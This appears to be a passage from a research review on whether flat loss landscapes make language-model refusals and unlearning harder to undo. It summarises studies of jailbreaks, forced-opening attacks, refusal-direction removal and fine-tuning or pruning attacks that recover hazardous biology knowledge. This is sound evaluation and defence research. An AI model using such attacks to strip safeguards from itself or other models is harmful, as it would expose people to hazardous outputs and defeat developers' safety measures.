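*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* addresses unequal weight changes, but only for a very small model and not for refusals. Its Gaussian-augmented optimizer (GO) adds random noise to all the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses that gradient to update the original ones. This lowers the average loss around the weights, whereas SAM targets the worst nearby loss. Chen and colleagues used GO to pretrain a 127-million-weight GPT-2, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Fine-tuning raised its loss on the pretraining text from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 for a model pretrained with AdamW.

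In shorter runs, they compared GO with SAM and with a form of dropout that adds noise to activations. The table gives the loss on the pretraining text under the largest random noise they tried and, separately, after fine-tuning on mathematics had moved every model's weights the same distance. Without noise or fine-tuning, all the losses were between 3.05 and 3.23.

| Pretraining method | Loss under random noise | Loss after fine-tuning |
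|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 7.41 | 7.64 |
| SAM, small perturbation | 6.62 | 8.10 |
| SAM, large perturbation | 5.01 | 5.88 |
| Dropout, weak | 4.97 | 11.79 |
| Dropout, strong | 3.72 | 7.47 |
| GO | 3.52 | 4.57 |

The model that was flattest under noise also forgot the least, which supports a causal role for flatness. But the link is weaker than the "strict correspondence" Chen and colleagues describe. Weak dropout made the model much flatter than AdamW did, yet the dropout model forgot far more, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.49. Fine-tuning also moved the weights only a hundredth as far as the random noise did, so a model can tolerate a lot of noise and still be fragile in the direction that training takes.

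The GO model learned Alpaca about as quickly as the AdamW model, so GO doesn't seem to work by making the model unable to learn. The experiment doesn't show whether flattening would protect refusals in a model 50 times larger or help against harmful training data.

### Repairing refusals along flat directions

Bach and colleagues use curvature to restore refusals after fine-tuning. They look for a weight change that makes harmful text less likely without damaging the new task. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful text and $H$ the Hessian of the loss on ordinary task data. Their update is approximately

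$$\Delta\theta=H^{-1}g .$$

Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes the step small where the ordinary loss is steeply curved and large where it is flat. Suppose two weights have $g=(1,1)$ and the ordinary loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The update is $(0.01,\,1)$. It raises the harmful-text loss about half as much as a plain step of $(1,1)$ would, but it raises the ordinary loss by only about 0.5 instead of 50.5.

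The repair cut harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 24.7% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, with little loss of general ability. On Qwen, the VISAGE score was 56.1 after the repair, compared with 21.1 for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 32.1 for SaLoRA, the highest score among the other defenses measured. The repaired model clearly responds differently to random changes in its weights, but VISAGE averages safety over a range of these changes, so part of the increase comes from the lower ASR at the starting weights. The update also wasn't designed to flatten the landscape, so a wider basin could be a consequence of stronger refusals.

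The repaired Llama was still easy to attack by controlling how its answer began. When Bach and colleagues forced it to start with four tokens that weren't a refusal, the attack worked 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the fine-tuned model without the repair and 47.4% for the model before fine-tuning. The main experiments don't include fine-tuning the repaired model again, the attack that a wider basin should help against most.

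### How strong is the evidence for a causal role?

The trials cover different parts of the question, and none of them covers all of it:

| Method | Comparison of flatness | Fine-tuning tested | Prompt attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShaPO | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | None reported | New harmful requests only |
| Unlearning with SAM | Plots | Relearning and unrelated data | Enhanced GCG |
| ASAM and LoRA | None in the main results | Harmless data | None in the main results |
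| GO | Loss under random noise | Harmless data, no refusals measured | None |
| AsFT | None | Harmless and mixed data | Two jailbreaks, no numbers given |
| Curvature-aware repair | VISAGE | Harmless data, before the repair | Forced openings |

Fan and colleagues come closest to testing the hypothesis, because their defense worked against kinds of attack that weren't part of its training. But they studied the removal of knowledge, and more thorough unlearning could explain their result. Chen and colleagues ruled out smaller weight changes as an explanation, but found that flatness was an unreliable guide to forgetting. ShaPO has the clearest measurement of sharpness, but its perturbation had only a small effect on Llama 3 8B when the rest of the training stayed the same.

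The trials make it plausible that sharpness contributes to fragility, since several methods that reduce it also slow the loss of trained behavior. They don't support the claim that sharpness is the main cause. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, extra safety training made refusals about 100 times flatter by one measure, but 100 harmless examples still removed most of them.

A stronger experiment would produce several versions of one model that differ in flatness but refuse with equal confidence and have equal general ability. Researchers would then fine-tune each version over the same distance in weight space and test it with jailbreaks not used in training. If the flatter versions were harder to break, confidence and smaller weight changes could no longer explain the difference.

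## Do models that break under weight changes also break under altered prompts?

Most attackers can only write prompts, so fragile weights would be a more useful warning sign if they also meant that a model was easy to jailbreak. In the largest comparison so far, by Che and colleagues, models that recovered suppressed knowledge after mild damage to their weights also tended to reveal it under adversarial prompts. But results from the strongest attacks on the weights barely predicted which models were vulnerable to prompts.

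### An argument from the embedding layer

Chen and colleagues argue in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that fragility to the worst weight changes implies fragility to input changes. They apply the trade between weight and input changes in a linear model to the first layer of a language model, which looks up an embedding for each token. Let $W$ be the matrix of embeddings, and let $e$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token, so that the token's embedding is $We$. Changing the matrix by $\delta_W$ and changing the input by $\delta_e$ give the rest of the model the same vector whenever

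$$\delta_W e = W\delta_e .$$

If some change to the embedding weights makes the model comply with a harmful request, the matching change to the input does too.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. An attacker who can edit the weights moves the first embedding to $(1,\,0.2)$. With the original weights, an input made of the first token plus 0.2 times the second gives the same vector.

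A match always exists if the token embeddings span the embedding space. This condition is easy to meet when a model has far more tokens than embedding dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that current models meet the condition.

However, the argument covers only the embedding matrix, which holds about 525 million of that model's 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning attacks usually change later layers as well. Changing a later layer is more like shifting the model's activations, and Mishra and colleagues' theorem suggests that a real prompt will almost never produce exactly the same shift.

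Even a complete version of the argument would show only that a damaging input exists, not which models are easiest to attack. In Chen and colleagues' worst-case tests, every model they plotted collapsed at the smallest step, so worst-case fragility didn't distinguish between them.

### What real tokens can reach

An attacker who can only write text has to replace one token's embedding with another's and can't use the points in between. In the example, the real token closest to $(1,\,0.2)$ is the original one, at a distance of 0.2, and the next closest is 0.8 away. The model's behavior after a tiny change may be a poor predictor of its behavior at another token's embedding.

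Chen and colleagues also prove that a model that tolerates random noise in its weights tolerates some token replacements. The bound is the same as their guarantee for fine-tuning, except that the distance the weights move is replaced by $D$, the square root of the sum of squared distances between the old and new token embeddings. For Qwen2.5 7B, they established an average safety score of at least 0.9 at a noise scale of 0.003, which guarantees a score above one half only while $D$ is below 0.0038. Even an average score of 0.9996 would raise that limit to only about 0.01. Two tokens whose embeddings differ by 0.001 in each of the model's 3,584 dimensions are 0.06 apart, so replacing one with the other would exceed either limit.

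Chen and colleagues acknowledge that few replacements are small enough to qualify. Their example of one that does is adding or removing the space before a word. They call this part of their analysis heuristic and exclude attacks that greatly change the number of tokens. The theorem also covers only replacements, so it doesn't apply to an added suffix.

The embedding argument therefore holds for attackers who can alter embeddings directly, but only experiments can show whether models that break under weight changes also break under attacks written as text.

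### Two ways to cancel safety training

The experiments of Jain and colleagues suggest another link, which doesn't depend on small input changes. Let $W_0$ be a layer's weights before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change that safety training makes. For an activation $h$, the layer computes

$$(W_0+\Delta W)h = W_0h+\Delta W h .$$

If refusals depend on the last term, an attacker can cancel it by fine-tuning the model to undo $\Delta W$, or by using a jailbreak that leaves the weights unchanged but produces an activation that $\Delta W$ maps to nearly zero. Jain and colleagues found that unsafe inputs aligned much more closely than safe inputs with the directions $\Delta W$ acts on. Jailbreaks shrank this difference, and stronger attacks made unsafe inputs harder to separate from safe ones.

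Weight attacks and jailbreaks can both target $\Delta W$, the weight change from safety training, but they aren't necessarily equally easy. Doubling $\Delta W$ would double the distance fine-tuning has to cover to undo it. It wouldn't change which activations $\Delta W$ maps to zero, so a jailbreak that produced one of those activations would work as well as before. Safety training that responded to more directions would leave fewer such activations, but it wouldn't necessarily move the weights any further. Two models could therefore be equally vulnerable to one kind of attack but not to the other.

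### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues measured how easily the same models break under weight changes and under altered prompts. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and saved eight checkpoints (versions of the model) during each training run. Adding one publicly available model gave them 65 models in total.

They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. The prompt attacks were GCG, PAIR, two other automated searches and a handwritten prompt. The tampering attacks altered embeddings, altered activations, pruned 15% of the weights, fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text, fine-tuned it on biology papers with LoRA, or fine-tuned all its weights on biology papers. They measured success by how much each attack raised the model's score on hazardous biology questions. Each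 attack had to use the same alteration for every question, so it couldn't succeed by forcing particular answers.

Three principal components, each a weighted combination of the 11 attacks, explained 89% of the variation in attack success between models. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. But the most important component separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks, including every prompt attack.

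The prompt attacks were strongly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97). Correlations involving tampering were more varied and generally weaker. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's online summary of the paper, lists how each kind of tampering compared with prompt attacks. The summary is a secondary source, but its numbers fit the results Che and colleagues describe in their text.

| Tampering attack | Correlation with the best prompt attack | Prompt attacks it beat | Average strength relative to prompt attacks |
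|---|---|---|---|
| Altered embeddings | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Altered activations | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 |
| Best fine-tuning on biology papers | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 |

Pruning was the weakest attack but the best predictor of vulnerability to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers, by far the strongest attack, predicted nothing. In a talk titled *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025), one of Che's co-authors, suggests using pruning to estimate how vulnerable a model is to undiscovered prompt attacks. Pruning is also quick, taking 224 forward passes compared with at least 5,120 for GCG.

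The high correlations may overstate the link. The 65 models come from only a few training runs, so Che and colleagues don't treat their p-values as formal tests. Checkpoints from early in a run have lost little knowledge, so no attack can restore much, while later checkpoints have lost more. This alone could make the results of two attacks correlate even if the attacks exploited different weaknesses. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had unlearned successfully, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

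### Predicting an attack the researchers couldn't see

The UK AI Security Institute supplied a private prompt attack that only the researchers affiliated with the institute could see. Tampering predicted the success of this attack less well than that of the others, but pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still correlated with its success.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict scores on a different biology test from the institute. A model's ordinary score on the original test already predicted these fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. After they controlled for that score, most kinds of tampering added little predictive power, again with the exceptions of pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text. Researchers rarely check a fragility measure against a simpler baseline in this way, although the baseline here was the model's knowledge, not its confidence.

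They also used linear regression to predict a model's worst result under any prompt attack from its results under three attacks. The best $R^2$ was 0.77 when all three were prompt attacks and 0.82 when they could include tampering. However, the comparison favors tampering. Each figure comes from the best combination of attacks, and the second search included every combination from the first, so its best $R^2$ could hardly be lower. Including tampering didn't consistently help predict average success across the prompt attacks.

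### Safe from prompts but not from fine-tuning

The best model from each unlearning method shows how much robustness to weight changes can differ from robustness to altered prompts. The scores below are the percentage of hazardous biology questions answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%, and the original Llama scored 70%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
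|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Representation rerouting trains a model to redirect its activations on unwanted topics to unrelated directions. Prompts recovered almost none of the unwanted knowledge from this model, while tampering recovered nearly all of it, so testing with prompts alone would have suggested the knowledge was gone. RMU was easier to break with prompts than representation rerouting but harder to break with tampering. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the gains from prompts and the gains from tampering is about 0.3, which could easily be chance with so few methods.

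A single training step on 64 excerpts from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The TAR model resisted both kinds of attack, but it had lost much of its ability to write fluently, scoring 0.12 on a conversation test compared with 0.78 for the original model.

Conversely, models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning can still fail under attacks that involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested such attacks on three open-weight models, including a version of Llama 3.2 1B with a "self-destructive" safeguard. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with a forced opening to the answer, and another removed the model's refusal direction. The safeguards failed, and harmful answers became substantially more common.

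### The refusal-trained models

Training a model to unlearn knowledge is different from training it to refuse requests, so Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B that other developers had released. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to answer them.

Three components explained 96% of the variation in jailbreak success. This is less striking than the 89% for the unlearned models, because nine models can differ from their average in at most eight independent ways. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the best of the five prompt attacks. With only nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so they could have missed a moderate one.

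The success of tampering attacks did correlate with that of Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that spreads a jailbreak over several turns of conversation. This is the most direct evidence that models whose refusals break under tampering are also easier to jailbreak. But the evidence comes from the same nine models, all derived from one original model, and one of them was built to comply.

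### A cautious estimate can rank models badly

Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and it matched or beat the UK AI Security Institute's attack on 60. Among the refusal-trained models, the only exception was the uncensored one. An evaluator can therefore fine-tune a model and use the result as a cautious upper estimate of what prompts could achieve. A developer can do this even for a model whose weights will never be public.

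Fine-tuning can give a correct upper estimate for each model without ranking the models correctly. The best tampering attack brought every unlearning method except TAR to between 57% and 71%, close to the original model's 70%. When an attack restores nearly everything in nearly every model, few differences between models remain to base predictions on. The worst-case tests by Hossain and colleagues had a similar problem because they made every model highly harmful.

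Pruning is weak enough to avoid this ceiling, which may be why it ranked models better. But it beat only a fifth of the prompt attacks, so it would make a poor upper estimate of their success. Evaluators who want both a safe upper estimate and a useful ranking will probably need two different tests.

The upper estimate is also only a pattern in these experiments, not a proven limit, so a new prompt attack could exceed it. Tampering did not generally outperform Cascade.

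### Attacks that travel, and curvature that doesn't

Even the highest of these correlations shows only that damage from one finite attack can predict damage from another, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis about local sharpness. Pruning sets 15% of a model's weights to zero, fine-tuning takes up to 50 training steps, and the attacks on embeddings and activations search through 600 forward and backward passes. Each attack tests the model after a sizable change, so it can reveal sudden or steep drops in safety that curvature at the starting point would miss.

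The results suggest that the average loss of safety under fairly large weight noise might predict jailbreaks better than the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian does. The two best predictors, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text, don't target the hazardous knowledge. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by how similarly they affected the models, these two fell into the same group as the prompt attacks that use no gradients. In these ways they resemble average-case damage more than worst-case damage, although pruning isn't random, because it removes the weights that matter least to the activations. Cheng and colleagues found that large perturbations were much more informative about generalisation than the Hessian trace was, but nobody has shown that the same holds for jailbreaks.

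Peng and colleagues found that small weight changes disable many existing jailbreaks. This shows that those particular prompts are fragile, but it also doesn't settle whether fragile models are easier to jailbreak.

### The missing regression

A direct test would record three things for many models or many prompts: how often jailbreaks succeed ($A$), how confidently the model refuses before any attack ($m$), and a local sharpness measure taken at the same point ($S$). Researchers would then fit

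$$A = a + b\,m + c\,S$$

and check whether $c$ is clearly different from zero, and whether including $S$ improves predictions for models and attacks left out of the fit. No published study appears to have done this. Studies that report sharpness alongside attack success either compare a handful of models or leave out confidence.

*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to such a test. It examines versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 that can save computation by answering from an earlier layer. For each model, the researchers ran GCG at full depth and at three earlier exits, and recorded the loss that the attack reached. The loss was lowest at full depth, where jailbreaks succeeded most often, and highest at the earliest exit. But the size of the differences varied greatly between the two models, and the researchers conclude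 that the loss tracks jailbreak success more consistently than it explains it. Measuring this loss also requires running the attack, so it can't replace one.

Pandey and colleagues provide a rough test. During their fine-tuning runs, they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, attacked the embeddings at each one, and measured how much the model's activations had changed since the previous checkpoint. These changes shrank as training went on, but the attack's success rate fluctuated without a consistent trend. This result shows that a plausible internal signal can stabilize while vulnerability keeps fluctuating, although the rate of activation change is not a measure of sharpness.

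Researchers could run the missing regression on the 64 unlearned models that Che and colleagues have released, comparing each model's sharpness with its resistance to prompt attacks. They would have to hold out all the checkpoints from one unlearning method at a time, as Che and colleagues did in their own regressions, because otherwise a good fit could reflect only differences between methods. For refusals, the 150 models that Chang and colleagues built would be more suitable, and the jailbreak prompts already tested on them would allow the same regression across prompts within a single model.
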